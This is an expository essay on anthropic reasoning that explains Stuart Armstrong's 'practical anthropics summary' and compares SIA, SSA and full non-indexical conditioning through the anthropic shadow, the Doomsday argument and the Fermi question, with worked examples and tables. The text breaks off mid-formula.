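# Stuart Armstrong's practical anthropics summary: when observer-selection updates matter

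## What the summary says and the ideas behind it

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from which observer one is. It addresses a familiar problem with evidence. As the statistician Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, we can't learn anything about people without telephones from a telephone poll. In the same way, nobody ever observes a planet or a history that has no observers in it. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter raised it for cosmology in 1974, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002. The effect matters whenever somebody uses the fact that we exist to argue about how easily life begins, or how dangerous the Cold War was. Philosophers disagree about how such arguments should go, and their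 methods can give answers that differ by enormous factors.

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who worked on these problems for years at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on large-scale risks that Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. On 8 July 2021 he published "Practical anthropics summary" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post is a few paragraphs long. It ends a series he began that May and summarizes it as a rule for people who want to use anthropic reasoning without first settling its foundations.

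### The rule and its supporting claims

*Practical Guide to Anthropics*, the sequence that collects the posts, also opens with this rule. It advises using the self-indication assumption (SIA) in ordinary cases, which means a person reasons as if she were a random draw from all possible observers. Armstrong then tells his readers to ignore that definition and "just do a conventional Bayesian update on your own existence". To do this, a person starts with a prior for each theory, which is the probability she gives it before considering the evidence, here her own existence. She then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

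The rule applies only under three conditions. There must be no exact copies, meaning observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from one's own. The problem must not call for advanced decision theory, which it may when one person's choice is tied to the choices of others who reason identically. And the question must not be "weird". Armstrong doesn't define the word, but he sets aside simulation arguments and Boltzmann brains (brains that form by chance from random matter).

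The rule is mainly supported by the claim that rival theories of anthropic probability are correct answers to different questions, and that the SIA questions are the more natural ones. The rest of the post deals with worries about SIA. One is that life must arise somewhere in an infinite universe, however unlikely it is, so our existence carries no information. *Anthropics in infinite universes*, a companion post, replies that the same argument would make our observations of gravity worthless, because gravity would seem to exist somewhere in an infinite universe by chance. Nobody accepts that conclusion about gravity, so infinity is a problem for probability in general and adds no further problem for anthropics.

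Another worry is that SIA commits its users to believing in a crowded universe. Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, answers that the update favours theories on which *we* were likely to exist, and makes other observers more probable only to the extent that their existence is correlated with ours. The summary gives the resulting increase in expected population as between 7 and 32 times, which is substantial but far smaller than the factors of a trillion in the standard objections to SIA. Armstrong adds that the Fermi observation, that we see no sign of alien civilisations, generally has a much stronger effect, because a great many apparently lifeless planets are stronger evidence than one inhabited planet.

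### Two answers to one coin flip

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, explains the rival theories with a story. A godlike AI builds a tunnel and flips a fair coin, then creates one person in the tunnel if the coin lands heads and 99 if it lands tails. Someone wakes in the tunnel, knowing the set-up, and wonders how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Her prior for heads is 1/2. Under SIA she counts all the people who might have woken in her place. For every heads world with one such person there is an equally probable tails world with 99, so one in a hundred of these people is in a heads world, and her probability of heads is 1/100. An ordinary Bayesian update gives the same result. Suppose the AI picks its people from a long list of M candidates. Her chance of existing is then 1/M on heads and 99/M on tails. Since the priors are equal, the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 99 whatever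 the value of M, and the probability of heads is again 1/100. An outsider who knew her name and learned that she existed would make the same update.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives a different answer. Under SSA, she reasons as if she were randomly selected from a set of *actual* observers, called her reference class. If the people in the tunnel are the only people who exist, a randomly selected person is certain to be in the tunnel whether the coin lands heads or tails. Being in the tunnel is therefore not evidence for either result, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

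The two methods differ over what she has learned. For an SIA reasoner, the evidence is that *she* exists, which was 99 times as likely under tails as under heads. For an SSA reasoner, the evidence is that a typical existing person is in the tunnel, which was bound to be true.

Now add N people who live outside the tunnel whichever way the coin falls, and include them in the reference class. Being in the tunnel is no longer a certainty. On heads it is true of one person in N + 1, and on tails of 99 people in N + 99. The SSA probability of heads becomes

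[1/(N+1)] / [1/(N+1) + 99/(N+99)]

| People outside the tunnel (N) | Heads under SSA | Heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Including a single stranger in her reference class changes her probability from 1/2 to about 1/3, even though the stranger has nothing to do with the coin and she will never meet them. If she narrows the class to people in tunnels, the stranger is excluded and her probability returns to 1/2, although the facts of the case haven't changed.

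The values in the SIA column do not change, and Neal shows why. He treats SIA as a correction to SSA. He first multiplies each theory's prior by the number of observers it puts in the reference class, then applies SSA as before. With ten outsiders, the class has 11 members on heads and 109 on tails, so the prior odds of heads to tails become 11 to 109. SSA then multiplies these by 1/11 and 99/109. The class sizes cancel, leaving odds of 1 to 99. They cancel for any class that includes everyone who could have observed what she has observed.

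### Why Armstrong calls both answers correct

Armstrong once held that questions about anthropic probability had no answer, but by 2021 he thought they had several, one for each possible meaning of "probability". Suppose the AI runs the tunnel experiment 200 times and gets 100 heads and 100 tails. It creates 100 people in the heads runs and 9,900 in the tails runs. Heads runs therefore contain 1% of the people who ever wake but make up 50% of the runs. If everyone who wakes guesses tails, 99% of the guesses are right, but in half of the runs everyone is wrong. SIA gives the 1% figure by taking a ratio of totals, while SSA gives the 50% figure by working out a proportion inside each world and then averaging over worlds.

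In everyday problems the two kinds of figure agree, so people rarely notice that they have a choice. Armstrong illustrates this with a version of the tunnel that has two lanes of traffic, with 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. A driver who cannot see her lane should assign a 1% probability to being in the left one. She gets the same answer whether she pools all the tunnels in all possible worlds or takes an average world by world, because every tunnel has the same mix of cars. The coin changes this because it makes the number of people depend on the thing that is in doubt.

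Armstrong uses the distinction to rebut the Doomsday argument, which is roughly that 90% of all humans are among the last 90% of humans, so we probably are too, and humanity will therefore probably end before its cumulative population reaches ten times what it is now. (The May post says a hundred times, but the 90% figure supports ten.) Suppose an AI creates 10, 100 or 1,000 people with equal probability and puts them in numbered rooms, starting from room 1. In each of these worlds, 90% of the people are in the last 90%. Someone who finds herself in room 100 can rule out the world of 10 people. The other two worlds remain equally likely, and each has exactly one person in room 100. She is in the last 90% if there are 100 people but not if there are 1,000, so her probability of being in the last 90% is 50%. Both percentages are correct, but the Doomsday argument wrongly applies the 90% to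 the person in the room.

None of this settles which figure to use, but a waker who must place a single bet needs one. Armstrong chooses SIA. No theorem establishes this preference, which he calls his "personal judgement". He finds ratios of totals more natural than averages of ratios. In ethics, he likewise prefers total utilitarianism (add up everyone's welfare) to average utilitarianism. Total utilitarians act much as SIA would recommend under his anthropic decision theory (ADT), a method for choosing actions without first assigning such probabilities.

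There are still reasons to favor SIA. Armstrong imagines planners of an interstellar mission who want to know their chance of meeting aliens. He suggests they want something close to the proportion of universes with humans exactly like us in which those humans go out and meet aliens, and that is an SIA question. The arbitrariness of reference classes also counts against SSA. Neal objects that a prior at least reflects beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class reflects no factual belief and so should not affect what anyone believes about the facts. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, an earlier post, describes a man and a woman with the same priors who both expect that only one sex will exist in future. If he counts himself among men and she counts herself among women, SSA leads him to expect a future of women and her to expect a future of men, and they still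 disagree after discussing it.

The best-known argument on the other side is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, since the bigger universe is already a trillion times likelier. Armstrong replies that this does not follow if the philosopher knows her birth rank. If she knows she is the 24,601st person ever born, for example, each theory predicts exactly one person with that rank, so SIA leaves the odds even. An SSA reasoner who knows her rank would be the presumptuous one, because she would favour the *smaller* universe by a trillion to one. But if the philosopher does not know her rank, and the bigger universe is like a trillion independent copies of the smaller one, Armstrong accepts that SIA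 favours the bigger universe by a trillion to one. His reply narrows the objection a good deal, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that counting observers should never outweigh an experiment.

### Is the rule just FNC?

A commenter on the summary asked whether the rule was "practically FNC", and added that some of the arguments against FNC seemed convincing. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which Neal proposed, a person should update on the fact that *someone* exists with exactly her observations and memories, including the trivial ones, but not on the "indexical" fact that this someone is her. The method needs no reference class.

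Neal illustrates it with an experiment in which philosophers have recruited between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Each subject sits alone and flips a coin three times. One of them gets heads, tails, tails and wants to estimate how many subjects there are. If she updates only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. But she also knows that some subject who got the sequence has her hair colour, her schooling and her opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any given subject fits the whole description is a tiny number ε, so the chance that one of n subjects fits it is very nearly n times ε. The probability of n subjects is then n/210, or about 0.095 for 20. She would get the same result by updating, as an SIA reasoner would, on the fact that she herself was recruited.

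FNC and SIA therefore agree when a person's experiences are so detailed that an exact match anywhere is very unlikely, and disagree when matches are likely. *Anthropics: Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is inconsistent* describes the problem, which the tunnel example illustrates. Suppose all the wakers begin with identical experiences. Someone with those experiences is certain to exist on either heads or tails, so FNC gives heads a probability of 1/2. Each waker then sees a random digit, 0 or 1, on her own wall, and one of them sees a 1. The chance that anybody would see a 1 was 1/2 on heads, but on tails, with 99 people looking, it was practically certain. The probability of heads therefore falls to 1/3. A second random digit lowers it to 1/5 and a third to 1/9. After ten digits it is about 0.0105, close to the SIA answer.

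The digits have nothing to do with the coin, and any other digits would have lowered her probability of heads in the same way. She could therefore have predicted the whole decline before she saw the first digit, and a person who is certain that she will soon think heads less likely has no good reason to wait before lowering her probability. If she forgets the digits, her probability rises back towards 1/2. Armstrong attributes this fault to the reference class. FNC amounts to SSA with the class "observers with exactly my experiences", and that class shrinks with each new observation.

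In practice, the commenter is right that FNC gives the same answers where the rule applies. The inconsistency matters little there because it depends on people with identical experiences, whom Armstrong's first condition excludes. Such people also do not stay identical for long. Armstrong notes that N copies can expect to have diverged once each has made many more than log₂(N) random observations. For the 99 people in the tunnel, log₂(N) is between six and seven, and a minute of ordinary life provides far more random observations than that.

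## Updating on survival and estimating extinction risk

In practice, the rule is a short procedure for working out how a person's own existence should change her view of rival theories.

1. Check that no exact copies of her are involved. Armstrong suggests assuming a universe that may be much larger than the part we can see, but is still small enough to contain only one of her.
2. Update on her existence, by multiplying each theory's prior by the chance that the theory gave her of existing and then rescaling.
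3. Update on everything else she knows, taking as her evidence "I saw this" and not "this is typical".

If theory Tᵢ has prior pᵢ and gives her a chance qᵢ of existing, the second step is the formula that Armstrong gives for SIA without copies:

P(Tᵢ | I exist) = pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …)

Armstrong illustrates the last step with hedge funds. Most of the funds an investor can see are successful. If she concludes that most hedge funds succeed, she has forgotten the ones that went bankrupt and disappeared from view. She would expect most visible funds to be successful even if most funds fail.

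The right update also depends on how someone gets the evidence. Suppose a sailor tosses a coin. On heads he has one child, in Amsterdam or Boston with equal probability, and on tails he has one in each city. A woman who goes to Amsterdam and finds a child of his should put the probability of tails at 2/3, because tails guaranteed a child there and heads gave only an even chance of one. But if a friend searches both cities and brings her one of the sailor's children, who happens to come from Amsterdam, she should stay at 1/2, because the friend would have found a child either way.

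### The cake and the bunker

Armstrong's simplest test of the procedure involves a coin and a cake. The coin's chance of tails is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the three are equally likely. Someone tosses it, covers it without looking, eats a cake, and then uncovers it and sees tails. Her probabilities for the three kinds of coin are now in the ratio 1:2:3, which makes them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. To find the chance that the next toss lands tails, she weights each coin's chance of tails by its new probability and adds up the results:

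1/24 + 4/24 + 9/24 = 14/24 = 7/12

Now she learns that heads would have meant poison in the cake, and that she would have died before seeing the coin. Armstrong holds that this changes nothing. Surviving the cake gives her the same evidence as seeing the coin land tails. Suppose 1,200 people play, 400 with each kind of coin. On average, 100, 200 and 300 people from the three groups survive. If these 600 survivors toss their coins again, about 350 of them, or 7/12, will get tails.

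In his other example, which is closer to the real question, a woman goes into a bunker in 1956. She is unsure whether the Cold War is stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, with a 75% chance. She comes out in 2020 and finds there was no nuclear war. Peace had a 75% chance under the first theory and 25% under the second, so the odds shift by 3 to 1 towards stability. If she began at even odds, she now thinks it 75% likely that the Cold War was stable and 25% likely that it was unstable and the world got lucky.

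This case is easy because the occupant of the bunker could have survived to observe a war. Many people have thought that the answer must be different for people who could not have survived one.

### The anthropic shadow

They argue that if a catastrophe had killed us all, we would not be here to notice. On this view, we were bound to find that we had survived, however large the risk was, so our survival is no evidence about the risk.

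Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this worry into a claim about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Geologists estimate how often such things happen from the traces they leave on Earth, but nobody can find traces of a recent catastrophe that wiped out all observers. The paper's name for this unobservable part of history is the anthropic shadow. In its simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

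PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 1/2 and Q = 1/10, this is 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as large, a ratio that Ćirković and colleagues call an overconfidence factor. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. One argument they criticize, made by the physicists Hut and Rees in 1983, is that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with far greater energy for billions of years without destroying them.

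The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the 5.5 comes from comparing a known chance of eruption with the frequency that survivors should expect to find in their past. A risk analyst knows the frequency and has to estimate the chance, so she must account for two effects. Survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, but given survival, the number of eruptions on record is evidence that they are more common than the record suggests. Thomas argues that these effects cancel.

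For example, suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

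An analyst would get the same combined figure by treating the eruptions as coin tosses and ignoring their potential to kill anyone. Once she knows that there was one eruption, the probability that humanity survived it is 1/10 under either theory, so survival can't favour either of them. Likewise, the survival term in the general model in *Anthropic Shadow* depends on how many disasters occurred and how deadly they are, but not on how likely they were to occur.

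Thomas explains when survivorship bias applies. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, their not having had fatal heart attacks is no evidence about the diet. But if he picked ten people on the diet when they were young and they all reached 100, that would be considerable evidence about it. So the dispute is about whether we resemble people who were selected because they survived.

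Thomas argues that we can treat Earth's record as evidence about the risk of eruptions, even though an eruption could have prevented our existence. Suppose Jack lives on Earth, where this is true of him, and Jill lives on Mars, where she is in no danger and would have been there to see a fatal eruption on Earth. Jill can clearly treat Earth's record as evidence. If they share all their records, the only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack should treat the record as she does. Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Some theories of anthropic probability deny this.

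The dispute greatly affects estimates of extinction risk. If natural hazards threaten humanity at a constant rate μ per year, our chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this model in 2019 with t = 200,000, the rough age of our species. They found that our survival is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. They worried that this result might be biased, because a species may need a long time to produce anyone able to study its history. Thomas replies that the extra factor for this delay is the same for every value of μ, so it drops out of the comparison. The estimate covers only natural hazards. Nuclear weapons have existed for only decades, so our survival alongside them is weaker evidence, closer to the bunker's 3 to 1.

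### Does every theory agree?

Armstrong has a quicker reply to the claim that the dead cannot observe. If we had won the lottery, no losing version of us would be around to observe the loss, so by the same reasoning our loss tells us nothing about the odds of winning, which nobody believes. He also gives a proof by Bayes' theorem. If survival left the probability of a safe world unchanged, then P(survived | safe) would equal P(survived), and so would P(survived | dangerous). The two worlds would then carry the same risk, which contradicts their descriptions as safe and dangerous.

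A commenter objected that the proof depends on what "survived" means. If it means that somebody like us survived *somewhere*, then with enough planets, survival was nearly certain in both worlds. Armstrong answered that it means the survival of the actual people now asking the question. An SIA reasoner will accept this, but an SSA reasoner doesn't have to, so his claim that every anthropic theory gives the same update on safety fails here.

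Take the bunker's two theories, and suppose that a war kills everyone on its planet and that several planets like ours each face the same risk independently. An SSA reasoner whose reference class contains only present observers finds that every member of the class lives on a planet that survived, so she learns only that the class isn't empty.

| Planets like ours | SSA odds for "stable" | SIA odds for "stable" |
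|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.14 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

With a thousand planets, she learns nothing from survival, which is the shadow argument's conclusion. But the result depends heavily on the reference class. If she adds an equally large generation that lived on each planet before the danger, the odds go back up to about 2.1 to 1, and if she adds a great many people whom the wars could not affect, they approach 3 to 1. "Every theory" is therefore too strong, although Armstrong warned that his advice was a little oversimplified, and the exception needs a rather special choice of class.

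There are good reasons not to choose that class. Suppose a player of Russian roulette picks at random between two guns that look alike, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. She survives the first round and must play again with either gun. If she has learned nothing from surviving, she should be indifferent between keeping her gun and switching. Yet about half of the players who always keep their gun will survive both rounds, compared with about one in a thousand of those who always switch.

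A later LessWrong post tries to close the gap with a thought experiment. A traveller chooses between two roads, takes road A, and meets a friend on the far side. The friend says that someone had booby-trapped one of the roads, and she infers that it was road B. She would draw the same inference if the friend had said that one road was blocked or painted bright pink, since she would have remembered either. The post argues that the deadly case is no different. Suppose the trap would have gone off at 10:00 but taken a moment to kill her. At 10:00 both the lucky and the unlucky traveller are alive and know which road was trapped, so both should update normally. The unlucky one then dies, but the lucky one learns nothing that could justify revising her answer.

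The post then applies this to history. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If he had failed and war had begun, some people would have survived to the next day and known about it. People alive on the real 28 October should therefore have treated the continuing peace as ordinary evidence of safety. Someone born later can talk to them and must accept their update, because by Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, rational people with the same priors cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The post extends this reasoning back through the generations, and then to the origin of life by imagining a machine that recorded it from orbit.

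All this depends on the assumption that a person should update the same way in the deadly and harmless versions of a situation. The post defends this by arguing that otherwise a traveller's estimate of present danger would depend on whether her doomed counterpart could have spotted the trap from the previous bend, or on how long neurons keep working in an explosion. That is a strong reason to accept the assumption, though not a proof. An SSA reasoner who counts only present observers can also reject the step from 1962, because her reference class differs from that of the people alive then, which in effect gives her a different prior. She would then have to accept that two people with the same historical evidence can rationally disagree about the Cold War because one of them was born after it.

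### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument uses our place in history to conclude that extinction is more likely than we thought. Much of its appeal comes from sound reasoning about a simpler case. Bostrom begins *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* with a hundred people, each in a separate cubicle. Ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. Each person should be 90% confident that their own cubicle is blue. It seems to follow that each of us should be 90% confident of being among the last 90% of humans.

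In Armstrong's numbered rooms example, the woman in room 100 could be in a world of 100 people or one of 1,000. Her chance of being in the last 90% is only 1/2, even though 90% of the people in each world are in the last 90%, because she has information about herself that most of them lack.

SSA gives her a different answer because it treats her as a random member of whichever world is real. Her chance of getting room 100 was then 1/100 in the smaller world and 1/1,000 in the larger. That favours the smaller world by 10 to 1 and raises her chance of being in the last 90% to 10/11, or about 91%. The Doomsday argument depends on this step, which Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identifies as setting the probability of a person's birth rank equal to one divided by the total number of observers.

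The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version of Bostrom's example with realistic numbers, in which humanity totals either 100 billion people (early doom) or 100 trillion (late doom). SSA multiplies the odds of early doom by 1,000, so someone who had given it a 1% chance would end up at 91%. Under SIA, she first multiplies the odds of late doom by 1,000, because the larger total offers a thousand times as many chances to exist. Updating on her early birth rank then cancels this exactly, leaving her at 1%.

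The LessWrong discussion *Doomsday Argument and the False Dilemma of Anthropic Reasoning* illustrates the disagreement with two bags of numbered slips, one holding 10 and the other 10,000. Someone hands you a slip with the number 6. If she chose a bag at random and then drew from it, the small bag is 1,000 times as likely as the large one to be the source. SSA treats our existence like this kind of draw. If she instead mixed all the slips together and drew one, the bags are equally likely, since each contained a single 6.

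Armstrong thinks the Doomsday argument doesn't answer the question people are asking. In his earlier post *Solving the Doomsday argument*, he takes the number of humans so far to be about 108.5 billion and asks what proportion of people with that birth rank live in a small universe. The answer is half if small and large universes are equally common. The Doomsday answer would apply if a time traveller picked one human at random from the whole of history. If the traveller picked you, that would be a bad sign for the future. Armstrong concludes that the argument fails because nobody has been picked this way.

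The case of a rower crossing an unfamiliar lake suggests the same conclusion. The lake may be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres across, and she has no idea which. After rowing 50 metres, she can't infer that the lake is small, because she was certain to pass the 50-metre mark on all three. This holds even though a rower spends very little of her time in the first 1% of a crossing, which is where she would be on either of the larger lakes. A defender of SSA will reply that a rower has to start at the shore, whereas nobody starts at birth rank one and moves up through the ranks. The analogy therefore won't persuade someone who already thinks of herself as a random draw from history, but it does show that an early position isn't always evidence of a short journey.

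Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, goes further and claims that *only* SIA can avoid the argument. If a world with more people is no more likely to contain me, and I am less likely to be early in such a world, then finding that I am early must favour a smaller one. Under SIA, a world with more people is more likely to contain me, which offsets that update. He accepts the presumptuous philosopher's verdict as a consequence of SIA.

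His examples show how strange the alternative is. Suppose a device will draw a number from 1 to 50 and destroy the world if it draws 47. If the world is otherwise likely to last long enough to have a thousand times as many people, an SSA reasoner who counts future people in her reference class should be about 95% confident that the next number will be 47. She can avoid this conclusion by excluding future people from the class. Adelstein finds this parochial and, in response, imagines a first man, Adam, who doesn't yet know who he is or when he lives. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human will have billions of descendants or none. When he learns that he is the first human, he must update heavily towards having none, unless he had favoured the populous world beforehand.

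This argument works against anyone who assigns probabilities before learning her birth rank and then updates them by Bayes' theorem. It is less clear whether it works against Thomas. He says that a person who knows who she is should give 47 its ordinary chance of 1 in 50, and he declines to base that judgement on what she would have believed in total ignorance of her identity. Adelstein could reply that the earlier beliefs implied by Thomas's answer favour populous worlds, just as SIA does. But Thomas can avoid the Doomsday conclusion without working out those earlier beliefs, so someone who finds SIA's larger claims hard to believe can reject the Doomsday conclusion without accepting them.

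## How far the update moves estimates of alien life and AI risk

Armstrong denies that SIA by itself implies many observers. Our existence should raise the number of civilisations we expect by an amount that depends on the prior, and he derives a simple formula for that amount.

Let ρ be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation. Someone who is unsure of ρ has a prior with mean μ and variance σ², so before she considers her own existence, she gives a random planet a chance μ of having a civilisation. If the true value is ρ, Earth had a chance ρ of producing us. To update, she therefore multiplies the prior probability of each value by the value itself and rescales. Her new mean is the average of ρ² divided by the average of ρ. Since the average of ρ² is μ² + σ²,

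new mean = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ × (1 + σ²/μ²)

The factor M = 1 + σ²/μ² is the population multiplier.

Suppose she starts out thinking every value of ρ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Her mean is 1/2 and her variance 1/12, so M is 4/3 and our existence raises her mean to 2/3. She then finds that Mars is dead, which has probability 1 − ρ. Updating on this brings her mean back to 1/2 and cancels the whole effect of our existence on the number of civilisations she expects.

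M depends on how widely her estimates of ρ spread compared with their mean, μ, so thinking that life is rare does not by itself make M large. With a uniform prior between zero and one in a billion, M is 4/3, and her mean rises from 0.5 in a billion to about 0.67 in a billion. If she is certain of ρ, M is 1. If she thinks that either every planet has a civilisation or none does, M is 1/μ, the largest value it can take, because her existence then proves that every planet has one.

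### Multipliers for planets, stars and galaxies

Armstrong's figures of 7 to 32 come from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the usual single guess for each factor with a range of plausible values. Each range has its own multiplier, M. If the factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the same holds for their squares, so the overall M is the product of the individual Ms.

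| Factor | Range | M | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a suitable planet develops life | Almost 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Chance that life becomes intelligent | 0.001 to 1 | 3.5 | 7 (per planet) |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Suitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 | 1.4 | 14 (per star) |
| Stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 | 2.3 | 32 (per galaxy) |

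The multiplier is larger for a galaxy than for a planet because our existence is also evidence that planets and stars are plentiful. Armstrong then roughly accounted for the Fermi observation by discarding every case with more than one civilisation per galaxy. This left an average of 0.027 civilisations per galaxy, and updating on our existence raised it to 0.56, a factor of about 21.

These averages greatly understate the change. In the first row of the table, the number of times life would arise on a suitable planet has a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This puts nearly half the probability on life being practically certain and nearly half on its being practically impossible. Updating on our existence lowers the probability that fewer than one suitable planet in a million develops life from about 45% to below one in 100 million, although the average only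 doubles. Sandberg and his colleagues did not make this update, and their conclusion that we may well be alone relies on the possibilities it nearly eliminates.

M can also be enormous. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of ρ follows a bell curve, is natural when ρ is the product of many uncertain steps. If ρ is almost certainly tiny, M is then e^(s²), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of ρ. M is about 200 if that standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 10, and about 1.6 billion if it corresponds to a factor of 100. Armstrong accepts that such priors are plausible, so his range of 7 to 32 applies to one set of estimates and isn't a general limit on SIA.

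### The presumptuous philosopher and the choice of prior

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who thinks SIA makes the bigger universe a trillion times likelier, also shows that the odds between theories can change much more than the expected average. Suppose that one planet in a trillion has a civilisation on a sparse theory, and every planet does on a crowded theory. If the theories start out equally likely, our existence makes the crowded one a trillion times likelier, but the expected share of planets with civilisations only rises from about a half to about one. If the sparse theory had started out a trillion times likelier, our existence would have made the two equally likely and raised the expected share from two in a trillion to a half, a 250-billion-fold increase. A philosopher who knows her birth rank should not update at all if the theories differ only in how many people are born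 after her.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the trillion-to-one verdict may be worth accepting. He compares it to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Some philosophers have spent decades trying to avoid that conclusion and ended up with theories that look worse. Carlsmith suspects that trying to avoid the trillion-to-one verdict has the same result. Under SSA, for example, people can become practically certain that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed it. They can also expect to move a boulder by resolving to have vast numbers of descendants unless it moves, since their early place in history would otherwise be too unlikely.

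He also argues that the verdict follows from a more modest one, the answer of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers wake a woman on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Suppose they instead woke her on both days however the coin landed. On waking, she should give each combination of coin and day a probability of 1/4. If she then learned that it wasn't both Tuesday and heads, three equally likely possibilities would remain, so heads would have a probability of 1/3, as SIA implies. If tails meant a trillion wakings, the same reasoning would make her almost certain of tails, and it is hard to find a number of wakings at which the reasoning should stop working.

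Carlsmith doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and he admits that someone can always invent a theory that adds copies of us faster than we can lower its probability. The two cases also differ because a fair coin fixes Beauty's starting odds, while nothing comparable fixes the odds between two cosmologies.

The LessWrong post about the booby-trapped road shows how much depends on those odds. It imagines a trillion planets and three different priors.

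| Prior | Inhabited worlds expected before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that life is on every planet or on only one | About 500 billion | About 1 trillion |
| Each planet has its own 50% chance of life | 500 billion | 500 billion and a half |
| Even odds that life is on the million planets with oxygen and water, or on a random tenth of all planets | About 50 billion | About 9 billion |

Armstrong objects to the first prior because "life is on only one planet" covers a trillion separate possibilities, one for each planet, which must share half the probability. If the planets are independent, our existence is evidence only about Earth, so the expected number of planets with life rises by half a planet. He recommends considering priors between these two, since life on Earth shows at least that stars exist and that chemistry can produce life.

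In the last row, the expected number falls to roughly a fifth only after we update on our planet having oxygen and water. Our existence alone favours the random theory by 100,000 to 1, because that theory has 100,000 times as many inhabited planets. The oxygen and water then favour the other theory by a million to one, which leaves it ahead by 10 to 1. The example therefore supports Armstrong's advice to update on everything one knows more strongly than it supports the claim that SIA can favour emptier universes.

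### What the empty sky adds

With the uniform prior, a thousand dead planets lower the chance that the next one is inhabited from 1/2 to 1/1,002. Our existence raises it to 2/1,003, almost double. More dead planets would lower the estimate further, but our existence can never more than double it. Armstrong therefore thinks the theories that gain the most probability are those that the absence of visible alien life doesn't count against.

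The update also applies to Rare-Earth theories, on which life needs an unusual combination of conditions. If Earth-like planets occur at a rate r and produce civilisations with chance p, our existence and the empty sky are evidence only about the product pr. We can't use them to tell whether good planets are scarce or life is hard to start. For that, astronomers would need to find dead Earth-like planets, or biologists would need to work out what life requires. If civilisations on gas giants arise independently of ours, the empty sky lowers our estimate of how common they are by the full amount, and our existence does not raise it. With equal numbers of rocky and gas planets and uniform priors, we would expect them to be half as common as civilisations on rocky planets.

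The "zoo" hypothesis is that aliens are common but hide from us. Our existence makes it more likely, and the empty sky doesn't make it less likely, but Armstrong gives it a low prior because it involves powerful beings controlling what we see. It also becomes less plausible as we look harder and become more visible ourselves. The empty sky also doesn't count against a late-start theory, on which advanced life has only now begun to appear. However, the average Earth-like planet is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, which counts against this theory. It would be more believable if life had needed to pass through stages on several planets before it reached ours.

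So far the sky has mattered more than our existence, but our existence matters more if civilisations might be extremely rare. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, combines the two. Let α be the rate at which civilisations that expand between galaxies appear, and v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The likelihood of our appearing now, in a galaxy that nobody has taken over, is proportional to

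α × e^(−αv³s)

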